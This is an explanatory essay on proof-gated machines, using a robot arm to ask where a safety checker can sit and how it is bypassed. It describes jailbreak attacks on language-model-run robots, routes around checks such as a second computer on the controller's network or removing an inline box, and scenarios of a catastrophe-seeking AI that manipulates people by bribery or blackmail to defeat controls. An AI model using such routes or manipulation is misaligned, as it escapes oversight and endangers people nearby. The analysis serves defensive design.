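# Where a device's proof check sits, and how it can be physically bypassed

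## What is a proof-gated device, and where can its check sit?

A proof-gated device is a machine that carries out a command only if a checker, which may be a program or a circuit, has accepted a proof that the command meets a stated rule. The rule might be that a drone stays out of an airport's airspace, or that a robot arm never enters the space where a person works. Whoever issues the command also supplies the proof, written in a formal language so that a machine can verify each step.

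*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed governing dangerous machinery with "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the action happens. Its examples include drones, robots, factories and the processors that run AI. In one scenario, a terrorist group uses an AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and disperses the result by drone. Under the proposal, the DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety, and the drone's control system would not let it fly without one, so the group would have to get past several independent checks. The advantage is that the proof can come from an untrusted source, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let an AI write both the code and the proof, but never the checker.

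The idea descends from proof-carrying code, introduced by George Necula in the late 1990s, in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run and the recipient checks the proof before running it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider family of such systems as having three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies the one against the other. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same principle to software, requiring an AI agent to prove that each payment or booking is acceptable before it goes through. There are far fewer examples among machines that move. No proof-gated actuator appears to be in wide use, and the evidence on how people bypass one comes largely from prototypes and from other devices that their makers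 lock against their users.

### Why checking is cheap

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Finding a proof therefore means searching an enormous space, while checking one means confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, which takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a verifier for the Metamath proof language that is only 300 lines of Python. Carneiro (2019) reported in *Metamath Zero* that Metamath's main library of mathematics, which many people built over many years, could be checked in under 200 milliseconds.

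An example from Linux shows where the difference comes from. The kernel, the core of Linux, accepts add-on programs only after checking that they cannot write outside their memory. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) discusses a program that writes two records, one after the other, into a space of 800 bytes. The first record takes *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *u* and takes at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it ends at byte 800 or before. But the kernel's analysis keeps a separate range for each quantity. It combines a start of up to 800 with a length of up to 800, calculates that the second record might end at byte 1,600, and rejects a safe program. The analysis has lost the relation *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800, which a proof of 33 steps and 852 bytes restores. A large program outside the kernel finds the proof, and the kernel only has to follow the steps.

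Sun (2025) first brought this scheme to the kernel's developers in the patch proposal *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. Sun put the solvers that find such proofs at more than 500,000 lines of code and the checker at about 5,000. The largest proofs, at about 8 megabytes, took the checker about three seconds. Most proofs are far smaller and faster to check. Cai and colleagues measured checking times of 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of their proofs and, with their own improved checker, a median of 55 microseconds for the rest.

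Whether that is fast enough for a motor depends on where the check happens. If a robot's controller issues a new target every millisecond, a 13-microsecond check uses about 1% of the interval. If the check sits further down the chain, at a transistor that switches every 50 microseconds, the same check uses about a quarter of the interval, and a 55-microsecond check finishes too late. These intervals are illustrative, and the check times were measured on a server processor, which is much faster than the chip in a typical motor drive. Proofs about moving masses may also be longer than proofs about memory. Tegmark and Omohundro address the speed problem by having the system remember which proofs it has already checked. This helps more with a program that runs unchanged a thousand times than with a movement whose safety depends on where the arm and the people around it are at that moment.

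Finding the proofs still takes a lot of work, though it is getting easier. He, Li and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, describe constructing large proofs for system software as highly manual. Cai and colleagues used AI tools to help write the proofs behind their checker, one of which runs to 52,398 lines. They did not need to trust those tools, because the proof assistant Lean checked every line. A proof-gated device relies on the same division of labour.

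### One command through a robot arm

For example, a small six-jointed robot arm stands on a laboratory bench. Its safety rule is that the gripper must stay out of the strip of bench where a person works. Someone tells the arm to put a vial in a rack.

The planning computer turns the instruction and a camera image into a path, a list of positions for the gripper to pass through. If an AI chooses what the arm does, it runs on this computer. The path travels over a network cable to the controller, an embedded computer that reads the angle of every joint and breaks the path into setpoints, which are targets for each joint that it updates many times a second. Each joint has its own motor drive. The drive's control electronics compare the setpoint with the measured angle and current, calculate how much current the motor needs, and encode that amount as a pattern of on and off signals. In the power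 stage, gate drivers use those signals to switch the transistors that connect the motor to its supply. Current then flows through the motor's windings and the joint turns.

This series of parts is the actuation chain, and a designer could put the checker at any of four places along it.

| Place of the checker | Data that reach it in the ordinary course | Data that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Instruction, camera image, model of the bench, whole path | What the later parts actually do with the path |
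| Controller | Path from the network, measured angles of all six joints | Instruction and camera image |
| Motor drive | Setpoint, angle and current of one joint | Angles of the other five joints |
| Power stage | On and off signals, supply voltage, motor current | Any target position |

The third row matters more than it may seem to, because the gripper's position depends on all six joint angles. A drive that receives only one of them cannot determine whether the gripper is over the rack or over somebody's hand, so it cannot evaluate the arm's safety rule from its own data. It can evaluate a simpler rule, such as a limit on the speed or force of its own joint.

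A designer could send the missing data down the chain with the command, but would then need some way to ensure the data can be trusted. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem in self-driving cars and describes the closest published design to a proof-gated arm. The car's main controller, which uses machine learning, assembles a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings and an interpretation of them. A small monitor checks the certificate before the action goes on to the actuators. If the car proposes to drive straight ahead, the certificate includes laser measurements dense enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. The sensor units sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but not forge them. Jackson and colleagues built this system on a model race car and formally verified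 the check on the laser data.

They state explicitly that the monitor still depends on the sensors, the low-level control and the actuators, which everyone has to trust. For the arm, a check in the planning software relies on the network, the controller, six drives and six power stages to follow the approved path faithfully. Each step closer to the motor leaves fewer parts to trust, but also less data about what the movement is for.

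### Three conditions on the checker

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what such a checkpoint requires. Anderson wrote it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or a device against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must meet three conditions: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it (now known as complete mediation), and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

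Anderson showed how a commercial system of the day failed these requirements. The Honeywell 635 had a hardware register that confined each program to its own area of memory, but the machine suspended this restriction whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system counted as the checker, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions made it far too large for anybody to verify. If a robot arm has a check in its planning software but its controller also offers a service mode for moving the joints directly, commands given in that mode likewise bypass the check.

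How much of this does a correct proof provide? Safety requires two statements to hold together:

1. If the checker accepts a command, the command meets the rule.
2. If the motor acts on a command, the checker has accepted it.

A proof attached to a command, together with a sound checker, establishes the first statement. The second depends on wires, parts and stored programs, which a proof about moving a vial doesn't cover. An owner who connects the motor to another drive makes the second statement false without refuting any theorem. If someone alters the checker's program, the first statement may no longer hold, because it was established only for the original program. So a flawless proof secures neither complete mediation nor protection from tampering.

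Tegmark and Omohundro write that under a provable contract "it is provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract". That holds only if somebody has also proved the second statement, for the hardware, against everything a person might do to it. They list as open problems a formal framework for hardware "from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers" and proofs that a device would detect every physical attack. Anderson left physical security out of his concept and assumed it would be adequate. That was reasonable for an Air Force computer room, but a robot arm in its owner's garage is unguarded.

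Even the condition on size, where proof technology should do best, takes work to meet. While formalising the 5,000-line Linux checker, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. One rule for comparing products ignored wraparound in computer arithmetic, where 64 times 2 in 8 bits comes out as −128. They used that error to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as proof of any safety condition. Their replacement checker has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. They still have to trust the compiler and the part of the kernel that generates the conditions to be proved. Their analysis also assumes that the adversary controls only the certificate, so it doesn't cover physical attacks on the device.

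### Rewiring, replacing, reprogramming

A bypass is any way of making the actuator act without the checker's acceptance. Rewiring leaves the checker working but brings a signal or current to the actuator by a route that avoids it. Replacing swaps the part that contains the checker for one that has no checker or that accepts everything. Reprogramming keeps the hardware and changes what it runs, including the stored rule and the keys the device uses to recognise approved software. Rewiring and replacing require physical access to the device. Reprogramming may need only a network connection, and a reprogramming method that works once can be shared as a file.

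Someone can also deceive the sensors. If they hold a photograph of an empty bench in front of the arm's camera, the checker may receive and accept a valid proof about a bench that does not exist. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) likewise points out that a robot program can provably meet a correct specification and still make a dangerous movement if the surroundings are misread. The remedy is better sensors, since moving the checker along the chain does little to help.

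How hard a bypass is depends on who attempts it. Three useful test cases are people who differ in their access to the device, their skill, their motive and what they risk if discovered.

The owner has the arm at home or in a workshop, for as long as he likes, with nobody watching. He usually has no special training, but he can follow instructions published by someone more expert. He wants a function the maker has withheld, a cheaper spare part, or an end to refusals he considers stupid. Unless a law or contract adds penalties, he risks little beyond the warranty and the arm itself.

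The technician has less time with any one device but is far better equipped, with tools, spare parts, service software and perhaps the maker's passwords. Opening the case is part of her job, so it attracts no attention. Her motive may simply be that a customer wants the machine running by the afternoon. But she works under her own name, often with a record of each visit, and could lose her job or licence if caught.

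The third person follows an AI's directions. He has whatever access comes with being an owner, an employee or a cleaner with a key, and the AI supplies some of the skill he lacks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, but he might also help without knowing what the job is for. How much he fears detection depends on why he is helping. He has no reason to hide the work if he believes he is fitting a routine spare part, but he may fear the AI more than the police if he is acting under a threat.

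## What does a check in the planning software prevent, and how is it bypassed?

The planning computer has data on the whole task, so a checker there can enforce rules about the task's outcome. For example, the laboratory might add a rule that the arm must never carry an open vial over a keyboard. To apply this rule, a checker needs data on what the gripper holds, whether the lid is on and where the keyboard is. A motor drive normally receives none of this data.

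Some rules also depend on what has already happened. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) required a robot, for example, to switch on the coffee machine before picking up a book and to visit the hallway at most three times. A fourth trip to the hallway involves the same movements as the third, so a checker can reject it only if it has a record of the earlier trips. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until".

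### Guardrails for robots run by language models

In Yang and colleagues' system, a person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic formulas, and an expert checks the translation. Software then converts the formulas into an automaton, which is a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. Another language model plans the task one action at a time, and a monitor checks each proposed action against the automaton. If the action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it, and the planner receives an explanation and tries again.

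In a simulated household, the planner with this monitor broke no rules and completed 98% of its tasks. When the same rules were written into its prompt instead, it followed them in only 54% to 62% of runs, depending on the kind of task. Yang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, with up to ten rules at once. The robot again broke no rules with the monitor, but followed them in only 34% of runs when they were in the prompt. They tested the robot on just two tasks and assumed that nothing mechanical would fail.

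*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that works without the expert and was tested against deliberate misuse. RoboGuard uses the map the robot builds as it moves. A separate language model turns general rules, such as not harming anyone, into specific ones for the current map, such as staying out of the region where a person stands. This model never receives the user's messages, so the user cannot use them to change the rules. An automaton then checks the plan against the specific rules, and if the plan fails, RoboGuard substitutes a safe one.

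The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model do something its training discourages. The harmful requests included blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. In simulation, RoboGuard cut the strongest jailbreak's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. On a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, that jailbreak succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and with none when it was running. The robot still completed every safe task with RoboGuard on.

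When an attacker could also read RoboGuard's internal state while refining the prompts, 5.2% of attacks succeeded in simulation. That attacker could still act only by sending prompts to the planner, so the figure measures how well RoboGuard resists clever wording. It doesn't cover attackers who send commands directly to the wheels.

RoboGuard checks plans with ordinary software, but a language model writes the specific rules that the software enforces. Ravichandran and colleagues traced the remaining failures to this model, which sometimes had to recognise, for instance, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When they removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the attack success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Neither RoboGuard nor the safety chip is strictly a proof gate, because the planner supplies no proof.

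A plan can also omit the detail that breaks a rule. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot sent to a hall. Its plan contains one action, "go to the hall", but the navigation software picks a route through a construction area that a rule forbids. The monitor accepts the plan because the plan doesn't mention the construction area. Das and colleagues ran the unmodified RoboGuard on 14 test cases, without a physical robot. It accepted two plans whose routes crossed the forbidden area, and in five other cases interface errors prevented any verdict.

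The remedy, GARV, expands each action into all the routes that the navigation software might choose, and certifies the plan only if every route satisfies the rule. If the software can follow a prescribed route, GARV also searches for a safe detour. With a hazard placed on the shortest route, it found one in 72 of 90 simulated tests, and the other 18 had no safe route within the permitted length. The certificate doesn't apply if the navigation software takes a route that GARV didn't check or receives commands from somewhere else.

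### How Proof-Carrying Contracts gates each call

Ciliberto and colleagues work out in detail what a proof gate at this level has to establish. Their tools make payments, book hotels and send documents, not drive motors, but the same reasoning can apply to a robot arm because the mathematics concerns states and the operations that change them.

The running example is a contract between a family and a travel agency whose AI agent arranges a three-night trip. The contract requires that, at every moment, the agent has committed at most 2,000 euros, sent the passport only to the consulate, and booked only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It also lists the tools the agent may use and the information the agent may see. Each tool comes with a model of its effects, which covers every state that might occur during a call, including states halfway through the call and changes that outsiders cause.

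When the agent requests a call, a program named the Airlock works out the obligation, which is the statement that the agent has to prove. Let C(*s*) mean that state *s* meets the contract's rules, and let D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) mean that a call with input *i*, starting from *s*, might pass through *s′*. For every state *s* that satisfies C(*s*) and matches what the agent can see while the contract is active, the agent has to prove both of these statements:

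1. D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) holds for at least one state *s′*.
2. C(*s′*) holds for every state *s′* for which D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) holds.

Statement 2 keeps every possible effect within the rules. Statement 1 is needed because if the model contained no effects for some call, statement 2 would automatically be true, and the agent could run a call whose effects nobody had described.

For a payment, if the agent has already committed 900 euros and wants to book a hotel that will charge at most *q* euros, it has to prove that 900 + *q* ≤ 2,000. A proof exists for *q* = 1,100 but not for *q* = 1,101. The Airlock records the new amount before it sends the payment instruction, because the merchant may charge the account any time after that.

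The agent sends the call together with a proof written in Lean. If the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock runs exactly that call and input. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message. In one episode the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel's rating is 5. That rating makes the required statement false, so the agent can't prove it, and the Airlock blocks the booking without having to detect the agent's motive.

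This differs from a list of permitted actions, whose author has to foresee every situation in which an action could do harm. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car. A crash is plainly an unsafe state, but it is much harder to identify every situation in which braking or steering could lead to one. Under a proof-carrying contract, the parties state only what must remain true, and the agent has to show that its next action will keep it true. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the rules then hold at every moment, whatever the agent requests. They leave to later work whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough in practice.

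Slow proofs would be a bigger problem for an arm than for a hotel booking. The world changes while the agent prepares a proof, so the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step of its own, and the proof must remain valid after a stated number of these steps. Suppose a proof takes two seconds to prepare and a person's hand can travel 1.5 metres in a second. To enforce a rule that the gripper must stay 20 centimetres from any hand, the proof would have to cover every position within three metres of where the hand started. That area includes the whole bench, so no movement would be allowed. The arm's original rule avoids this problem because the strip where the person works stays in one place.

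Momentum causes another difficulty. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It still meets a rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer stop in time. They distinguish the states that meet a rule now from the smaller set of states in which a controller can keep meeting it. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the control step has to act before waiting becomes unsafe. For the arm, it would have to start braking while the gripper can still stop short of the strip, which requires accurate speed and braking data from the controller.

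### When commands reach the arm without passing the gate

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) points out that security in a robot run by a language model can fail at any boundary between the user interface and the low-level controller. A check on the planner's output applies only to commands from the planner.

Ciliberto and colleagues analyse what happens when someone can run a routine without supplying a proof, which they call ungated access. Their argument uses three of the assumptions behind the guarantee:

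- Coverage: the model of each tool includes everything that can really happen during a call.
- Fidelity: the recorded state remains a true description of the world.
- Adequacy: if a true description of the world meets the rules, the world is safe.

Suppose an approved call is running, and the recorded state is true and meets the rules. An ungated action then makes the world unsafe. If the record hasn't changed, it still meets the rules, so by adequacy the world would be safe if the record were true. Since the world is unsafe, the record must be false, and fidelity has failed.

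Suppose the record changes and correctly describes the unsafe world. If the rules are adequate, the record must break them. In that case, either the model of the call left this state out and coverage has failed, or the model included it, which means statement 2 was false and the call was never admissible. If the record still meets the rules, the rules were inadequate.

The same thing can happen to the arm if its controller accepts paths from any computer on its network and the owner connects a second one. While the arm is following a path to the rack that the planning software has proved safe, the second computer can send a target inside the strip where a person works, and the gripper will go to it.

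If the controller reports joint angles only to the computer that sent the latest command, the planning software's record still wrongly places the gripper near the rack. If the controller reports to both computers, the record correctly places the gripper inside the strip, but the model of the approved movement contained only positions along the path to the rack. The proof was valid for that model, which did not include a second computer.

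The designer could widen the model to include every position that the arm can reach at any time. Then every movement might pass through the strip, so the agent could not prove that any movement is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a gate can end up rejecting every request in this way. Their system is then useless but still safe, provided that it can keep to the rules while it waits. The arm does not meet this condition, because the second computer can still move it while the planning software waits. Widening the model also does not correct a record that has become false, since it only adds states for the checker to consider.

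The proposed solution is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. Only the Airlock holds the credentials for the payment account, and the payment provider has to refuse any instruction that arrives without them. For the arm, the controller would likewise have to refuse any path that lacks a valid signature from the planning software.

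Some access can safely remain unchecked. A second computer that only reads the joint angles cannot move the motors, and a service mode is harmless if the controller limits it to slow movements at the far end of the bench. In all of these arrangements, the protection depends on the controller. A check in the planning software can stop an AI that has no other route to the motors, but it cannot provide complete mediation by itself.

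### What an owner needs, and what trace he leaves

Ciliberto and colleagues did not test a bypass by the owner of a device, so we have to infer from the design how much work it would take.

If the controller accepts paths from any computer, the owner can bypass the check with access to the controller's network socket, an ordinary computer, and software that produces paths in the controller's format. He doesn't have to open the case or defeat any cryptography. The main drawback is losing the use of the original planner. For a simple job, such as moving a box back and forth across the strip, a short list of positions may be enough. If he wants an arm that follows spoken instructions and avoids obstacles, he needs another planner of similar quality, or a copy of the original with the check removed. Once an expert has produced that software, other owners only need a copy.

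A controller that demands a signature makes the check harder to bypass, because the owner needs either the signing key or a way to make the planning software sign what he wants. If the software runs on an ordinary computer that he administers, he can probably read or change the files that contain the program and the key. He could also leave the proof checker alone and replace the safety rule with one that every movement satisfies. The checker would still accept only valid proofs, but those proofs would no longer show that a movement is safe. If the maker keeps the rule and the key in an isolated part of the processor, the owner has to attack that hardware to reach them, and he may find it easier to attack the controller instead.

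The technician may not need to prepare anything special, because service software for calibrating joints or testing a new motor probably sends movements to the controller without using a planner. The most likely trace is the record of her visit.

The traces the owner leaves depend mainly on who keeps the log. The Airlock keeps an append-only log of its readings and of every accepted request with its proof, and both parties to the contract can read it. If an arm had such a log, and its planning software kept receiving joint angles while a second computer controlled the arm, the log would contain movements that match no accepted request. If the owner unplugged the planning computer, the log would stop, as it would if nobody were using the arm.

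Under a travel contract, a third party whom both sides trust can run the Airlock. An arm's log would more likely be on the owner's disk, where he could delete it or restore an earlier copy. The log could serve as evidence against him only if its entries reached someone else as the planning software wrote them. The only physical sign of the bypass might be a cable plugged into an existing socket on the arm. Once the owner reconnected the original computer, no sign would remain unless the controller recorded where its commands came from.

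The parties to a proof-carrying contract verify the Airlock by remote attestation, in which a computer sends a signed report of the software it is running. Such a report could reveal an altered checker or a weakened rule on the planning computer, but not that a second computer had been connected to the arm in its place. The original could keep running the approved software and sending accurate reports while the second computer drove the arm.

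## What does a check in the controller prevent, and how is it bypassed?

When the check was in the planning software, a second computer could bypass it by sending paths directly to the controller, which accepted them from any machine on its network. Putting the check in the controller prevents this because the AI's planner, the owner's laptop and the technician's service software all reach the motors through the controller. It can check every setpoint, whatever its source, just before sending it to the drives.

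The controller also reads all six joint angles, which is enough to keep the gripper out of the strip where a person works, but the rule against carrying an open vial over a keyboard has to stay in the planning software.

The protection ends at the controller's output sockets, which connect to the drive through ordinary cables. If the drive accepts setpoints from anything plugged into it, an owner can bypass the check by plugging in a substitute controller. Altering the checker might be easier still, depending on how well the designer has separated it from the rest of the controller.

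| Where the checker runs | What everyone has to trust | Connections that stay open below it |
|---|---|---|
| In the controller's firmware | All of the firmware, the processor and the sensors | Cables from the controller to the drives |
| In an isolated part of the same chip | The isolated code, the hardware that isolates it, the sensors | Cables from the controller to the drives |
| In a separate box on the cable | The box and its sensor data, plus the controller if the box sits above it | Every cable below the box |

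### A checker in the firmware

The simplest option is to add the checker to the firmware, the program stored permanently in the controller. The joint angles are already in memory there, and the check adds little delay. But the checker shares that memory with the code for networking, calibration and the controller's other tasks. A mistake in any of this code may let an intruder overwrite the checker or the limits it applies. The whole firmware therefore counts as the checker by Anderson's standard, and so much code is very hard to verify.

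Small computers called programmable logic controllers run industrial pumps, valves and conveyor belts. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021), modern controllers accept only legitimate firmware, but anyone with network or USB access can typically change the control program that runs on top of it. If the checker were part of that control program, the same person could delete it without having to exploit a mistake.

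Makers protect firmware with secure boot. When the device starts, a small program that nobody can rewrite calculates a hash of the firmware, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. The program compares this hash with one the maker has signed and runs the firmware only if they match. In larger systems, each program checks the next one in the same way before starting it. If an owner removes the checker from the firmware, the arm therefore won't start unless he has the maker's signing key or finds a flaw in the start-up program.

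Secure boot examines the firmware only as it loads. It does not stop an attacker who exploits a memory error while approved firmware is running, as Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) point out in *CyFence*. It also accepts anything the maker has signed, which may include service software that lets the technician move the joints without a check.

### A checker in an isolated part of the chip

A trusted execution environment puts the checker in a part of the processor that the operating system cannot read or change. The best-studied version for machines that move is TrustZone, which ARM builds into many of its processors. It gives the processor a secure and a non-secure state. Non-secure code cannot reach secure memory, and the designer can also allow only secure code to use the port to the motors. This second restriction is essential for a proof-gated arm because ordinary software could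 otherwise send setpoints to the drives without calling the checker.

Hasan and Mohan (2019) tried the approach on a robot gripper in *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks*. The gripper opened when its motor received a pulse value of 577 and closed at 420. A malicious program sent much higher values, which stopped the gripper from picking up or releasing anything. With the protection on, a modified Linux kernel passed each command to a checker in the secure state, and the checker blocked the false ones. It could also limit how many commands a program sent in a given period, because a burst of commands can damage a motor.

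Switching between the two states takes time. In *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, Hasan and Mohan (2023) measured about 66 milliseconds per switch on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer, running Linux. One of their test devices was a robot arm that had 250 milliseconds to pick up an object, move it, drop it and return. When they checked all four commands, the arm missed its deadline. So they checked only two in each cycle, picked at random so an attacker could not predict which commands would go unchecked. The designer gives each command a weight, and an optimisation program uses game theory to find the best odds for choosing each pair against an attacker who responds to the designer's strategy.

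With cycles of 250 milliseconds, this system detected an attack on the arm after three cycles (0.75 seconds) on average, and within 12 cycles (three seconds) in 99% of trials. That delay might be acceptable on an assembly line if the worst outcome is a missed object. But selective checking gives up complete mediation to meet the deadline. If every pair is equally likely, a single false command goes unchecked half the time, and a single movement is enough to hit somebody's hand.

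The switch can be much faster. Hasan and Mohan measured 2 milliseconds in a simulation of a smaller processor without Linux. Longari and colleagues used a real board with the same type of processor and measured 12 microseconds to switch there and back. Their check took another 490 microseconds, or 15 if the board looked up values calculated in advance, for a total of 502 or 27 microseconds. They studied a controller for a car's anti-lock brakes, which has 5 milliseconds for each cycle. An arm that issues a new target every millisecond could also use the faster version, which would take 2.7% of the interval.

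Longari and colleagues use a check for anti-lock brakes that is simpler than a proof. The brakes are designed to hold the wheel's slip, a measure of how much it skids, at a target value. The researchers calculated from the brakes' design how quickly the slip should settle. At time *t* it must be within e^(−*ωξt*) of the target, where *ω* and *ξ* are constants that describe the speed and damping of the response. If the slip leaves this narrowing band, the checker switches control to a backup controller that is not connected to any network.

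In a simulation, a car normally took 62.87 metres to brake from 35 to 5 metres per second. An attacker who changed the target slip from 0.12 to 0.9 added 27.81 metres. With the checker running, the same attack added 0.99 metres, because the backup took over after 0.18 seconds.

This check responds after the wheels have acted, so it limits harm but doesn't prevent it. In 0.18 seconds, a gripper moving at one metre per second travels 18 centimetres, which may be too far when a hand is nearby. A proof gate would instead have to examine each setpoint before it reaches the drive. Longari and colleagues also assume that data from the car's sensor network is trustworthy, so false readings could still cause the checker to make errors.

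A compromised operating system might leave the checker intact but deprive it of processor time. This is harmless if the arm is stationary, but a moving arm needs further commands to brake. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on a drone by running the flight controller inside TrustZone, under a small trusted operating system that also decides when Linux may run. If Linux withholds messages from the ground, the flight controller continues without them and keeps the drone stable.

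Habeeb and colleagues had difficulty finding products that use trusted execution environments in this way. Deployed machines appear to use these environments mostly for secure boot and cryptography, so running a motion checker inside one is still largely a research idea. Habeeb and colleagues also leave attackers with physical access to the chip out of their threat model, as do Hasan and Mohan in both of their designs.

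### A separate box on the cable

A checker in a separate box has its own processor and memory, so a fault in the controller cannot corrupt it. *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues, 2014) describes a Raspberry Pi placed on the cable between an industrial network and a programmable logic controller. The Pi checks whole programs before they load, but not individual commands.

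Such a controller runs its program many times a second, each time reading the sensors, calculating, and setting its outputs. The Raspberry Pi first works through the program with symbols in place of sensor readings, so it can group all readings that lead to the same symbolic result. Without this grouping, a single decision based on a 32-bit number could create 2^32 cases. The Raspberry Pi then builds a graph in which each step represents one run of the program, and searches it for any sequence of steps that breaks a rule.

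In one test, McLaughlin and colleagues added code to a traffic-light program to turn both directions green after one normal cycle. The checker rejected the program and reported the timer values that would trigger the fault. An engineer could use those values to find the line responsible.

Looking 10 steps ahead took less than three minutes on average. At 14 steps, building the graph alone took 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi. An attacker could try to exploit this limit with a program that obeys the rule for 14 steps and breaks it on the next. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checker could also reject any program able to produce such a long series of different outputs, though this might rule out some legitimate programs.

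Three minutes is far too long to check each movement of an arm, but it might be acceptable for the controller's program, which could stay the same for months. The AI's paths are only inputs to that program, so if a checker established that the program never sends the gripper into the strip, whatever path it receives, the individual paths would need no proofs. But the geometry of six joints is much more complicated than a set of traffic lights, and the six test programs included nothing like it.

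The box also sits above the controller, so a person who plugs a laptop directly into the controller bypasses it. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not protect against a privileged insider with physical access. It also cannot stop altered controller firmware from ignoring the approved program. They suggest adding a switch on the factory floor to bypass the box in an emergency.

Lanotte and colleagues put a box below each controller. They simulated a water treatment plant on a laptop and used three Raspberry Pis as its controllers. Each box was built from a chip whose circuits the designer can configure. The box passes sensor readings up to the controller and commands down to the pumps and valves. It can let a command through, suppress it, or insert one the controller should have sent. Lanotte and colleagues prove that the resulting sequence of actions always follows the rule,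 and that the box leaves correct sequences unchanged.

They then infected the controllers with five pieces of malware in turn. One stopped a controller from closing a valve, which threatened to flood the second tank. The box on that controller had a rule about the first tank only, which it enforced correctly while the second tank overflowed. Lanotte and colleagues had to add a rule that the valve must close whenever the neighbouring controller requests it. With suitable rules, the boxes stopped all five attacks, including one that rapidly opened and closed a valve to wear it out while the water stayed at a normal level.

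The box must itself be secured, but Lanotte and colleagues argue that it has a much easier job than the controller. Its rule depends on the physics of the plant, which seldom changes, so it needs no internet connection, USB port or updates while it runs. That is a good argument that the box can resist malware, but they assume that the attacker has no physical access to it, and an owner does. If the plugs match, he can take the box out and connect the controller directly to the drives in a few minutes, without programming anything. He can put it back just as quickly, and the only trace may be a gap in the box's log.

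### Governable AI

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed published argument for a gate at this level. It assumes an AI with "infinite intelligence" that seeks catastrophe, has the system's complete design and source code, and can identify every vulnerability in the system. It claims that even this AI cannot get a dangerous command past the gate.

Their example is a self-driving car. The AI runs on one computer, and the cameras, steering and brakes connect to another, the controller. A rule enforcement module on the controller receives each command from the AI and can pass it on, change it into a permitted one, or do nothing. If a steering angle is too sharp for the current speed, for example, a rule might reduce it to the largest safe angle. The AI supplies no proof, so this is not strictly a proof gate. The module can evaluate the rules itself because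 they are written in a language that allows no recursion or probabilities.

Engineers write the module's software, while specialists such as a traffic authority write its rules separately, in something close to ordinary language. Each group signs its work on a computer that stays offline. The signing key is stored in a chip on a USB stick, and the chip signs files without releasing the key. Several people might have to sign a rule together, as in a parliamentary vote. When the controller starts, secure boot checks the operating system and the module with the help of a dedicated security chip. The module then checks the signature on the rules.

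Wang and colleagues identify nine ways in which the gate could fail and give a defence for each:

| Attack path | Defence |
|---|---|
| Faults in the rule module | Keep it small, test it exhaustively and verify it formally |
| Gaps in the rules | Assume that people can write adequate rules |
| AI sends commands directly to an actuator | Operating system gives only the module access |
| Altered rule module | Signature check before it loads |
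| Altered operating system | Secure boot |
| Altered secure-boot platform | Platform protects itself against software attacks |
| Altered signing program | Signature check on the offline computer |
| Altered rules | Signature check when they load |
| Stolen signing key | Key never leaves its chip |

Most of these defences depend on secure boot. The operating system keeps the AI away from the brakes only while the system itself is intact, which secure boot is supposed to guarantee. This leaves a gap even against software attacks, because secure boot can show that the operating system (Linux in the prototype) is the approved version, but not that the approved version is free of flaws. An AI that can identify every vulnerability would presumably find a memory error of the kind Longari and colleagues describe, and could exploit it after the system had started.

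The formal proof is short. Let *q* be an adequate rule, *c* any command and *s* any state of the car.

1. The controller loads a module only if its hash matches the signed one. Assuming that different files never have the same hash, the loaded module is the approved one.
2. By the same reasoning, the loaded rule is *q*.
3. By assumption, applying *q* to any command *c* in any state *s* gives an acceptable command.
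4. Therefore the loaded module's output is always acceptable.

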